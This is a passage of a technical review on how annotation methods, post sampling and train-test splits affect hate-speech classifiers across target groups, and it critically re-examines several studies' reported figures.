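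A majority vote can turn a slight lean that all annotators share into a large difference between labels. For example, each annotator might call a borderline comment toxic with probability 0.50, but with probability 0.60 if it mentions Muslims. If they vote independently, this gap of 0.10 grows to 0.15 with three annotators, 0.18 with five and 0.29 with fifteen. The gap grows because the vote labels many comments toxic that each annotator was only somewhat more likely to call toxic. Real votes are less independent, since almost everyone agrees on plainly toxic comments, so the gap would grow less in a whole corpus.

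As the crowd grows, the gap approaches the gap in the true labels, but only if enough annotators are competent. If competent annotators are right at least 75% of the time and the rest are always wrong, which is the worst case, the competent ones must make up more than two thirds of the crowd to guarantee this result. The 15% example fails the condition if the in-group's judgement counts as true, because the average annotator then gives the true answer only 42% of the time.

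Singer and colleagues simulated crowds of up to 40 annotators. When most annotators were competent, a majority vote increased the gap in crowds of fewer than 15, but the effect faded in larger ones. When most annotators were wrong more often than right, the gap under majority vote did not converge to the true one. It did converge under a method that weights annotators by their past accuracy, because the method learned to treat an unreliable annotator's vote as evidence for the opposite answer. But learning this required posts with known true labels, and for hate speech, somebody would have to decide whose judgement determines those labels.

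The researchers also propose a correction called FairCrowd. It starts with an estimated probability that each comment is toxic, such as the share of annotators who said so. It then moves the decision threshold away from one half by the smallest amount that brings the gap below a chosen limit. If half the comments mention the group, the threshold might become 0.6 for those comments and 0.4 for the rest.

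On 5,000 Jigsaw comments, FairCrowd had a higher F1 score than an older method that flips labels until the gap is small enough. On Measuring Hate Speech, where hateful comments are less common, the two methods did about equally well. Reducing the gap usually lowered F1.

Equal shares of toxic labels are a questionable goal for hate speech, because comments that mention a frequently attacked group may really be toxic more often than other comments. Making the shares equal would then require wrong labels. The correction also uses only the group that a comment mentions, not the annotators' identities, so it could equalize the shares without recovering any judgements by the targeted group.

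### Training on all the votes

If the votes are still available, a team can train on all of them instead of only the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three ways of training BERT on HateXplain, including training on majority labels and on soft labels. HateXplain's annotators chose between hateful, offensive and normal.

The third classifier had a separate output, called a head, for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The heads shared the part of the network that reads the text, but each learned only from its own annotator's labels. The researchers classified each new post by averaging all the heads' predictions.

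They then measured how often each classifier matched the majority label, separately for posts where the annotators had agreed and posts where they had not.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with the label "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
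| Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels changed almost nothing. Separate heads improved results on posts where annotators agreed but worsened them where annotators disagreed. The last row covers posts that some annotators labelled hateful and others offensive, with none choosing "normal". The classifier trained on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong, where confidence is the probability a classifier gave to its own answer.

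Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can restore what a majority vote discards, and that annotation has to change. They suggest replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a scale of harm. They also recommend recruiting annotators from the communities under attack and providing them with fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support.

The accuracy figures are weak support for this conclusion because they treat the majority label as correct. A classifier that learned a dissenting annotator's view perfectly would be marked wrong on the disputed post, even though keeping minority votes should help classifiers learn such views.

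The published figures allow a rough estimate of the classifiers' accuracy if every annotator's vote counted. On a disputed post, the majority's answer matches two votes out of three and the dissenter's matches one. By this measure, accuracy over the whole test set is about 0.644 with majority labels, 0.647 with soft labels and 0.648 with separate heads. The order is reversed, although the differences are too small to matter. Soft labels and separate heads still bring no clear benefit, but they no longer appear to reduce accuracy.

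Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads is another weakness. Averaging the predictions for 106 annotators is close to taking a vote of the whole pool, so the majority can outvote a minority, as 101 real annotators did in the earlier example. Averaging many different opinions also tends to lower confidence on any post. Lower confidence on wrong answers would be more useful if confidence stayed high on right ones, but the researchers compared confidence only on errors. They suggest testing jury learning, in which a classifier predicts the votes of a panel whose make-up its operator chooses. HateXplain cannot support such a test because it has no demographic data on its annotators.

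The "minority" in this study is whoever was outvoted. With three votes per post, that person may have had different values or may have misread the post. Three annotators who shared a single view but each answered wrongly one time in five would disagree on 48% of posts in a two-way choice. HateXplain's annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, so the amount of disagreement alone is not evidence that they had different values.

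Muhumuza and colleagues looked for better evidence in the words annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels for hateful-or-offensive posts, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3. Average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, not a significant difference.

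The overlap between the words that dissenters and other annotators highlighted makes it unlikely that most dissenters had overlooked the offending words. However, it does not show whether two people who highlighted the same slur disagreed because one misunderstood the instructions or because one judged the slur offensive but not hateful.

The researchers also emphasise that 42.6% of disputed test posts were split between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the 33% expected if the three possible pairs of labels were equally common. The remaining 57.4% had at least one vote for "normal". For many platforms, that disagreement matters more because it concerns whether the post is harmful at all.

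The study reports a test set of 1,892 posts, but its class counts (548 offensive, 594 hateful and 782 normal) add up to 1,924. The larger number is probably right, because the accuracies on agreed and disputed posts combine to the published overall accuracy of 0.691 for majority labels if there are 1,924 posts, and to slightly less if there are 1,892. The error is too small to affect the comparison.

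Results from other corpora are more favourable to keeping the votes, though not consistently. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that, on Arabic comments about women, soft labels made classifiers match the annotators more closely on contested comments but less closely on unanimous ones.

Belay and colleagues worked with 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotions and sentiment. Instead of giving each annotator a head, they grouped annotators who tended to agree:

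1. For each pair of annotators, they calculated agreement on the posts that both had labelled, using Cohen's kappa or, where several labels could apply, the overlap between the labels.
2. A clustering algorithm put annotators with high agreement in the same group. The number of groups was the smallest number of annotators that any post had, usually three.
3. Each group's majority became that group's label for the post.
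4. A classifier with one head per group learned all the groups' labels.

In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, eleven annotators formed three groups. The grouping requires no demographic information, and a classifier head trained on a group has more data than one trained on a single annotator. Classifiers with a head for each group usually did better than classifiers trained on majority labels. But Belay and colleagues also used majority labels as the correct answers, so their results suggest that learning several views separately can help a classifier predict the majority label, without showing that it helps predict the outvoted annotators' labels.

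### Estimating the targeted group's judgement

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict how members of the group targeted by a post would rate it. They argue that these people are usually well placed to judge whether the post harms their group, because they bear the consequences and probably have the most relevant experience.

Their system works in three steps.

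1. A language model reads the post and writes a list of the groups it may harm. Fleisig and colleagues trained this model on Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts with written target labels. The system then replaces variants such as "Latinx folks" with a standard name.
2. A second model predicts how offensive a particular annotator would find the post, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). Its input is the post together with a short description of the annotator, including race, gender, politics, use of social media and opinions on toxic comments.
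3. The system looks for annotators whose descriptions match a predicted target group, predicts each one's rating and averages the results.

The ratings came from an existing corpus in which five Americans rated each comment and each person rated about 20 comments. Fleisig and colleagues used 97,620 comments for training and 5,000 for testing. Their baseline model predicted the average rating from the text alone. The figures below are average errors in points on the rating scale, except for variance, which measures how spread out the ratings of one comment are.

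| What the model predicted | Error, text only | Error, full model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Average of all annotators | 0.49 | 0.41 | 16% |
| Variance among all annotators | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| One target-group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Average of target-group members | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |
| Variance among target-group members | 1.69 | 1.22 | 28% |

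The improvement in the group average matters most for moderation. An error of 0.59 is still large on a four-step scale, and the system made larger errors for the targeted group than for annotators as a whole. It had less training data on group members, and averages of one or two people vary more than averages of five.

It is not clear how much of the gain came from demographics. A model given only an annotator's race had an error of 0.88 for individual ratings, the same as the model given no information about the annotator. Adding the annotator's opinion on toxic posts and social media use lowered the error to 0.79, which matched the model given full demographic information.

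Fewer than 9% of the full descriptions fitted more than one annotator. If the same people appeared in the training and test data, the model could therefore have partly learned the habits of individuals instead of groups. Adding annotators' ID numbers to the text did not reduce the error, which counts against this explanation, but Fleisig and colleagues think that their language model makes poor use of such numbers. The question is still unsettled, and testing the system on annotators who were absent from the training data would settle it.

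The procedure also depends on identifying the right target. Fleisig and colleagues checked the predicted target groups by hand for 100 comments. The list was exactly right for 58% of them and at least partly right for 81%. For about one comment in five, the system would report the views of the wrong group. If it mistook a sexist comment for a racist one, for example, it might report the views of Black annotators instead of women's.

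The errors in the table do not reflect mistakes in identifying the target group. The researchers compared predicted and actual ratings for members of the group the system had chosen, so the error was low whenever the system predicted that group's ratings well, even if it had chosen the wrong group. The average error for the people a comment actually targets could therefore be higher than 0.59. Measuring any difference would require a larger set of comments whose targets people have labeled.

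Identifying the target correctly may be of no use if the corpus lacks the right information about its annotators. For the mosque comment, the system might correctly identify Muslims as the target. But it could not find the Muslim annotators, because the corpus records how important religion is to each annotator, not which religion they follow.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend using predicted opinions to find posts on which a group probably disagrees with the majority, then asking members of that group about the posts or sending them to human moderators. They warn against using these predictions as a substitute for recruiting people. They also point out that a post accusing one group of harming another may need the judgement of both groups.

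### One prediction for each pair of groups

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026), published in November, presents a related method that needs each annotator's demographic group but no survey answers or individual records. It uses multi-task learning (MTL), in which one model learns several related tasks and shares part of its network between them. Each task is to predict how one group of annotators judges posts about one target group.

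A separate head for every pair would need 16 heads for four annotator groups and four target groups, and 400 for twenty of each. Many pairs would also have too few labels to learn from. Gupta and colleagues therefore add separate components together:

representation = text + annotator group + target group

score = output of the annotator group's head + output of the target group's head

When the model learns from an Asian annotator's label on a post about Black people, it updates only the head for Asian annotators, the head for posts about Black people, and any parts that all groups share. It has one head for each annotator group and one for each target group, so 20 of each would need 40 heads rather than the 400 needed to cover every pairing.

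The model produces one probability per annotator group, and the operator then chooses how much weight each group gets:

final probability = sum over annotator groups of (weight × probability that this group finds the post toxic)

For a post about Black people, the model might predict 0.70 for Black annotators and 0.40 for each of three other groups. If only the targeted group counts, the final probability is 0.70 and the post is classified as toxic. With equal weights, the probability is 0.475 and the post is classified as harmless. Gupta and colleagues call the choice of weights normative, meaning that it depends on whose judgement ought to count, which no experiment can decide. The operator can change the weights without retraining the model, but the researchers note that this also makes misuse easy, because someone could give all the weight to a privileged group.

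The experiments counted only annotators of the same race as the target. The researchers used posts from Measuring Hate Speech about Asian, Black, Latino and white people. They compared two versions of their model with a model that receives a text description of the annotator, an approach based on Fleisig and colleagues' work, and a model that considers only the target. They also repeated the test with targets that a classifier had detected, since a platform would not have target labels from people.

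| Model | F1, annotated targets | F1, detected targets | Recall gap, annotated targets | Recall gap, detected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, every annotator's label | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| New method, one label per annotator group | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Annotator described in text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Target group only | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The new method had the highest F1, averaged with equal weight for each group, and the smallest recall gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group recall. Using detected targets instead of annotated ones lowered F1 by 0.04 to 0.07, although the detector was right only 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the group. Even with annotated targets, the best version missed almost half of the posts about Asian people that Asian annotators considered toxic.

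None of the compared models was trained on majority labels, so the experiment does not measure what is lost in a majority vote. The closest comparison is between the first two rows, where combining the labels within each group before training lowered F1 by only 0.01 with annotated targets and 0.02 with detected ones.

There is also little in-group data. White annotators account for 76% of the data, and only 621 posts have both an Asian annotator and an Asian target. The test set contains a fifth of the posts, so the results for Asian annotators are based on about 124 posts. Recall uses only the toxic ones, so a few posts could noticeably change the recall gap.

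### Separating group opinions from careless answers

Fleisig et al. and Gupta et al. treat every label as a sincere judgement, although some annotators click at random. Traditional methods for finding careless annotators instead estimate one true answer per post and treat anyone who often disagrees with it as unreliable, which makes annotators with a minority view look incompetent.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, present a statistical model that estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators. It also estimates each annotator's competence, θ, which is the probability that the person answers seriously. Serious answers always match the label of the annotator's own group, while careless ones follow that person's guessing habits:

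probability of an answer = θ × (1 if it is the group's label, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × probability of guessing it

An annotator with a competence of 0.9 who guesses evenly between two answers gives the group's label with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The model uses only the answers and the annotators' groups to estimate the labels and competences that best explain those answers. If a few women disagree with the men but agree with one another across many posts, the model attributes the difference to the group, whereas if one woman disagrees with everyone, her estimated competence falls.

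Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. They created 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and four other traditional methods became worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG still recovered most of it, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one true answer per item.

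The minority still needs enough votes. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views when it made up 30% of the annotators, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. Both cases average 1.5 minority votes per item. In the earlier example, where the targeted group is 15% of the pool, each post would need ten annotators to reach that average, and most corpora have three to five.

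These simulations followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, including that everyone in a group has the same true opinion. But members of real groups disagree with each other. In Measuring Hate Speech, for example, many Black and white annotators leaned the opposite way from their group's median. NUTMEG would treat much of this disagreement as carelessness, so it preserves a minority group's opinion when the majority disagrees, but not the opinion of someone who disagrees with their own group.

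Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings from POPQUORN to train classifiers with a head for each demographic group, and measured how closely the predictions matched each group's distribution of answers. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than majority labels, MACE's labels or the unprocessed votes. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Hate speech is much closer to offensiveness than to politeness, so there is little evidence yet that NUTMEG would improve a hate speech classifier.

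### One standard or several

For Wang and colleagues, how to treat disagreement depends on the purpose of the corpus. A single label suits prescriptive guidelines, but when researchers ask annotators for their own views, it removes the variation the researchers set out to collect.

Platforms have good reasons to use one prescriptive standard for content moderation. They have to leave a post up or take it down, and users can follow a written rule more easily than a forecast of how different groups would vote. Under such a rule, a dissenting annotator can be mistaken. Someone who marks an attack on Hindus as harmless because they believe the policy covers only race has misread the policy, and keeping that vote would add label noise.

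Annotators' prejudice is another reason not to keep every vote. A soft label would include the answers of annotators with racist beliefs, who are less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Giving the targeted group more weight would reduce these annotators' influence, but someone would have to decide who speaks for the group. Its members would also have to read abuse about themselves, which Muhumuza and colleagues warn can be psychologically harmful.

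Supporters of preserving annotators' disagreement can reply that a written rule still needs interpretation. A policy may prohibit attacks on a religion without settling whether the mosque comment is one. Clearer wording may help if annotators disagree because the policy is vague, but if they understand it the same way and differ over how much harm the comment does, someone's judgement has to prevail.

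A majority vote gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the annotators, so using one is still a choice about whose judgement counts. In the data that Gupta and colleagues used, white annotators would have 76% of the influence whichever group a post was about, a weighting few teams would deliberately choose for posts about Asian people.

The two approaches conflict more over how to decide on a label than over what data to store. A team with the individual votes can still calculate a majority label, apply a policy through discussion or give more weight to the targeted group, but no team can recover the votes from the majority label alone. If the votes are published, with as much information about the annotators as privacy allows, a platform can still enforce one standard while others measure which annotators that standard overrules.

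## How post selection and train-test splits affect results across target groups

Even if every label is correct, a classifier's score for a target group depends on which posts a team collected about that group and how the team split them into training and test data. If nearly every hateful post in a corpus is about Muslims and nearly every harmless one is about something else, a classifier can score well by recognising the subject, and a random split will not reveal this.

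### Why teams search for hate

Random sampling yields too few hateful posts about any one group. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets are hateful. If a tenth of those target a particular group, a team would have to label about 3.1 million random tweets to find 900 hateful ones about that group.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six corpora of abusive posts and found that none was a pure random sample. Three combined a random sample with posts that were likely to be abusive, for example those by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three consisted of posts found through topics, search terms or pages that attract abuse. In these topic-based corpora, 33% to 51% of abusive posts contained an openly abusive word, compared with 65% to 77% in the first three. Searching by topic therefore seems to bring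 in a larger share of implicit abuse, which is usually harder to classify.

Other teams search for a particular sentence pattern. *Implicitly abusive language* (2021), a position paper, argues that existing datasets make implicit abuse hard to learn, and recommends dividing it into subtypes and studying each separately. For abuse of identity groups, a team can search for sentences in which a group's name comes before a negative verb. This search finds abuse that contains no slurs, but only in sentences of that form and only against the groups on the team's list.

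### How a search ties labels to a group

Suppose a team finds 500 hateful posts by searching for "mosque" and adds 500 harmless posts drawn at random. If one random post in a thousand contains "mosque", the word will probably appear in at most one of the harmless posts. A classifier that flags every post containing the word will be right almost every time, in both the training and test data. This shortcut fails if the harmless posts come from the same search, because the word then appears in both classes.

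Wiegand and colleagues found shortcuts like this in a widely used corpus of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of its sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the corpus and applied it to 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so at least 325 of its 350 flags were false positives.

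The researchers then removed 25 topic words from the corpus and repeated the usual test. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100. When they instead removed the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used, it fell to 76.3. Both sets of words are small parts of the vocabulary, and Wiegand and colleagues expect the corpus to contain other biased words.

A classifier can also use a tweet's author as a shortcut. One account, whose name disparaged Islam, had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could learn the style and favourite subjects of these three people and appear to have learned to detect racism and sexism.

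Classifiers trained on this corpus scored only 53 to 62 on the other five corpora. Those corpora also differ in platform and definition of abuse, so the drop does not reflect selection bias alone. The football experiment is better evidence because the new tweets came from the same platform and the researchers checked by hand how many were abusive.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effect of selecting posts by search from the effect of where the posts came from. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from Wikipedia discussion pages and from Civil Comments, some at random and others by searching for topics such as immigration and feminism. The figures below are F1 scores for the abusive class.

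| Source | Random sample | Many topics | One topic ("Trump") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 65.6 | 52.0 | not tested |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 | 38.9 |

Searching for many topics lowered F1 by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments, but with random samples, F1 differed by 32 points between the two sources. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the search method. Searching for a single name gave a higher score than random sampling, possibly because more of the comments it found were abusive (13.6%, compared with 8.1%). A classifier trained on a narrow corpus can therefore score higher than one trained on a broad corpus, even if it would be less useful elsewhere.

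### Training on one sentence pattern

Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, tested how well classifiers trained on one sentence pattern handle other sentences. Their training data came from a 2022 collection by Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, who searched Twitter for sentences in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women were the subject of a negative verb. In a typical hateful example, the writer claims that one of these groups is contaminating the planet. The search used the groups' ordinary names and no slurs, and 57% of the resulting tweets were hateful.

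The more varied test data were the 798 implicitly abusive tweets from AbuseEval that the same team had relabelled for identity abuse. Parent and colleagues trained three classifiers, all much simpler than a modern language model. A support vector machine fits a boundary between the classes, a random forest combines many decision trees, and naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. They avoided large language models because the test tweets might have been in those models' original training data.

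The figures below are macro F1 scores. With two classes of equal size, random guessing would score about 50.

| Test data | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| More varied tweets | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Varied tweets, with harmless posts as the negative class | 51.8 | 44.1 | 59.9 |
| Varied tweets, only hate against the four training groups | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
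| Varied tweets, only hate against other groups | 52.3 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Varied tweets, after adding a fifth of them to the training data | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

Scores fell by 15 to 21 points on the more varied tweets, and the random forest was barely better than guessing. Testing on a random split of the original collection had not revealed this problem. Parent and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to syntax, meaning that the classifiers had learned from one sentence structure and performed poorly on others.

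### Other explanations for the drop

The two collections differed in their negative examples as well as in sentence structure. The negative examples in the training data were harmless sentences, whereas 393 of the 403 in the varied tweets were abusive but aimed at something other than an identity group, such as a single politician. A classifier that detected abuse perfectly would therefore flag 788 of the 798 tweets, and its macro F1 would be only 36.

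Parent and colleagues anticipated this problem and replaced the 403 negative examples with tweets labelled not abusive in AbuseEval. Naive Bayes improved by about one point, but the other two classifiers became worse, so the abusive negatives alone do not explain the drop. However, the harmless training sentences all named one of the four groups, while the replacement tweets could be about anything. The researchers consider the replacements further from the training data than the original tweets.

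Target groups matter more for some classifiers than for others. When the hateful tweets attacked only the four groups in the training data, naive Bayes scored 65.3, recovering almost half of its original drop. The support vector machine recovered about a quarter and the random forest about a twentieth. Parent and colleagues conclude that the change of groups is not the main cause of the drop, which fits the support vector machine and the random forest better than naive Bayes. They do not report how many hateful tweets attacked the four groups, so it is hard to know how reliable these differences are.

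The collections also differ in their definitions and annotators. Parent and colleagues count liberals, teachers and a politician's supporters as identity groups in their own guidelines, but the training collection had no examples about such groups. The researchers acknowledge a "strong probability" that category boundaries vary between the collections.

The random forest gained 20 points after only about 160 of the varied tweets, a fifth of the total, were added to the training data. Parent and colleagues take this as confirmation of a syntactic bias, but the added tweets also taught the classifiers the new definition, the new groups, and that abuse of individuals belongs in the negative class. The gain shows that simple classifiers can learn to sort the varied tweets, but not whether syntax or one of these other differences caused their earlier poor performance.

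The word "syntax" may also be inaccurate, because Parent and colleagues do not specify which features their classifiers used. If the classifiers only counted words, as such classifiers often do, they could not represent sentence structure. The search pattern would then have affected them through vocabulary, for example by filling the training data with unusual negative verbs.

A cleaner test would change only the sentence structure. Researchers could rewrite the training sentences in other forms, keep the groups and the meaning the same, and have one set of annotators label both versions under one definition. If scores fell as far on the rewritten sentences as they did in the experiment, syntax would be the likely cause. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that classifiers trained on a narrow search do poorly elsewhere, but weak evidence of why.

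### Four ways to split a corpus

A team with only one corpus can still make the test harder by choosing which posts to hold out. Each kind of split excludes some information from the training data but leaves other information in.

| Split | What training and test data still share | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Users, topics, search terms and target groups | How well does the classifier handle more posts collected in the same way? |
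| By user | Topics, search terms and usually target groups | How well does it handle new users in the same discussions? |
| Target-disjoint | Users, platform, general insults, and any posts with wrong or missing target labels | How well does it detect hate against a group it has not been trained on? |
| By a model's internal features | Users and, to varying degrees, words and target groups | How badly can it fail on kinds of post that are rare in training? |

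A platform can use a random split to estimate how a classifier will perform on similar posts next week, if the corpus resembles the platform's traffic. Corpora built by searching for posts rarely resemble that traffic.

Splitting by user prevents a classifier from scoring higher by recognising a prolific author, but it may be impractical if a few people wrote most of the hate. In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so either the training set or the test set would have fewer than 30 of them. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author when building a corpus. Users may also specialise in attacking one group, so a split by user can accidentally become a split by target. Many published corpora leave out user names for privacy, so researchers who use them cannot split by user.

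A target-disjoint split imitates a situation that platforms face, such as a sudden wave of abuse against a group missing from the training data. But the group is "unseen" only in the sense that it is absent from the labelled posts. The text used to pretrain a language model already includes a great deal about Muslims or Puerto Ricans, some of it abusive.

### Training on one group and testing on another

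Yoder, Ng and colleagues made the most systematic comparison across target groups in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022). They built a corpus for each of ten groups with posts from four sources: Civil Comments, Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and Social Bias Frames. For each group, they took equal numbers of hateful posts from each source, so that no source would dominate, and set the share of hateful posts at 30%. They then trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on each group's corpus and tested it on all ten.

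Averaged over the ten groups, F1 for the hateful class was 68.7 when the training and test groups matched and 31.6 when they did not. Flagging every post would score 46, so the average classifier did worse than that when the groups differed. It mostly failed by missing hateful posts. If at least 30% of its flags were correct, the share that random flagging would get right, an F1 of 31.6 means it caught between 19% and 33% of hateful posts.

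Training on hate against some groups transferred much better than training on hate against others. The classifier trained on hate against Jews scored 79.9 on hate against that group, the highest of all, but only 17.7 on hate against LGBTQ+ people. Transfer could also be one-sided. Training on hate against Muslims and Arabs gave a score of 57.3 on hate against Jews, while the reverse gave only 25.5.

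The team then combined the groups into three categories.

| Test data | Trained on race or ethnicity | Trained on religion | Trained on gender or sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate about race or ethnicity | 76.6 | 56.3 | 48.1 |
| Hate about religion | 73.7 | 78.5 | 48.4 |
| Hate about gender or sexuality | 41.8 | 30.2 | 70.9 |

Classifiers trained on hate speech targeting race or religion did particularly poorly on hate speech targeting gender and sexuality. Yoder and colleagues suggest that racial and religious hate overlap, since people often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group and attack Jews on both grounds. They also found that the most distinctive words in hate against a group often came from its history and from stereotypes about it, such as "oven" and "gas" for Jews or "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier that has learned to treat "oven" and "gas" as signs of hate gains little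 from them when detecting hate against LGBTQ+ people.

Corpus size is another possible explanation, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. The training set for women had 27,960 posts and the one for men had 1,832, and the classifier trained on women beat the one trained on men even at detecting hate against men, by 58.6 to 47.2. But the classifier trained on the small set for men transferred better on average than those trained on the much larger sets for Jews and LGBTQ+ people.

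Differences between target labels probably contributed too. Jigsaw's labels record which groups a comment mentions, so a toxic comment could enter the corpus for men without attacking men. "Priests" was among the ten most distinctive words in that corpus, which suggests part of it was about the clergy. This may be one reason the classifier for men did so poorly even on its own group.

Two details of the data preparation could have distorted the gap in opposite directions. In the first published version of the paper, whose figures appear here, the team describes copying some posts to enlarge small groups and then splitting each corpus 60/40. If the copying came first, each copied post in the test data had about a 60% chance of having a duplicate in the training data, which would raise scores for matching groups. The team also placed a post about Chinese women in the corpora for both Asian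 people and women. Unless the team kept such posts on the same side of every split, a classifier for one group could have been trained on some of the other group's test posts, which would raise scores for groups that do not match. Neither problem seems large enough to produce a difference of 37 points.

In a separate experiment on seven corpora, Yoder and colleagues removed hate against socially dominant groups, such as men and white people, and replaced it with other hate. Classifier scores improved significantly in two corpora. Scores also improved in two when the team instead removed hate against equally common groups that were not dominant. This suggests that including hate against dominant groups does not especially hurt a classifier's performance, and that covering fewer groups can sometimes raise scores regardless of which groups are left out.

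### Newer tests with held-out groups

*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) introduced GetFair, a method intended to treat groups equally even if they are missing from the training data. GetFair filters the numerical representation of a post to remove information about its target before a classifier labels the post as hateful or not. During training, a second network learns to predict the target from the filtered version, while the filter learns to prevent accurate predictions. Another network generates the filter from the group's name, so GetFair can produce one for a new group.

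Chen and colleagues held out two groups, or two kinds of identity, at a time. They compared GetFair with five other methods for reducing bias, all based on the language model BERT. They measured fairness as the average difference between each group's error rate and the overall rate. With only two groups and no posts about both, the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, so this average is half the gap. The last column shows the approximate gap for false negatives, which is twice the published figure.

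| Corpus | Held-out groups | GetFair, F1 | Best other method, F1 | Gap in GetFair's false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Muslims, white people | 72.6 | 68.5 | 1.7 points |
| Jigsaw | Women, Black people | 77.2 | 61.6 | 11.4 points |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Religion, sexuality | 65.9 | 66.9 | 0.8 points |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Age, disability | 73.0 | 71.2 | 2.5 points |

GetFair had the highest F1 in three of the four tests. In the fourth, another method had a higher F1 but was right on only 50% of posts. A classifier that flagged every post in a balanced test set would get almost exactly the same scores, and it would appear perfectly fair because it would treat all groups equally badly. Fairness figures therefore mean little without accuracy figures. GetFair also had a gap of about 11 points between women and Black people, which is far from equal treatment, although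 the published average of 0.057 makes the gap look small.

Chen and colleagues did not train the same classifier with the held-out groups included, so the experiment does not measure how much worse a classifier performs when a group is missing from training. GetFair also receives human-assigned target labels for the test posts, whereas an automatic target detector might fail on exactly the new groups.

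Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, tried to separate new groups from new ways of attacking them. They started from PLEAD, a corpus of 3,535 posts in which annotators had marked the phrases that name a target, make a threat or compare people to something less than human. They used language models to generate about 364,000 posts, called U-PLEAD, that combine each target with each kind of expression equally often. In U-PLEAD, other groups are compared to terrorists as often as Muslims are, so a classifier cannot learn that the comparison is hateful only when Muslims are the target.

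The TARGET benchmark has eight tests of about 1,000 machine-written posts each. One test combines familiar expressions with new targets, including Nepalese people, Puerto Ricans and veterans. Another combines familiar targets with new expressions, and in a third both are new. The models had to choose between four kinds of hate and "not hateful". Some only chose the category, while others marked the relevant phrases and derived the category from them.

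The scores below are for models trained only on U-PLEAD. They give the fairest comparison because the team selected "new" expressions that do not appear in U-PLEAD, and models trained on PLEAD may have seen some of them.

| Model and task | New target | New expression | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, category only | 50.3 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| Gemma, phrases and category | 55.1 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA, category only | 51.3 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
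| LLaMA, phrases and category | 53.4 | 54.0 | 50.9 |

New targets were barely harder than new expressions, and with about 1,000 posts per test, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. All the scores are low compared with the 75 or more that these models reached on ordinary PLEAD posts after training on PLEAD. But TARGET has no test with hateful posts in which both the target and the expression are familiar, so the low scores could come from the artificial posts rather than the new targets.

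The benchmark's labels are also unreliable. An expert checked 100 posts from each test and found that 76.25% were labelled with the right category, so even a perfect classifier would score only about 76. When Calabrese and colleagues replaced three quarters of the PLEAD training data with U-PLEAD posts, scores on new targets rose by 1 to 4 points.

### Splitting by a model's internal features

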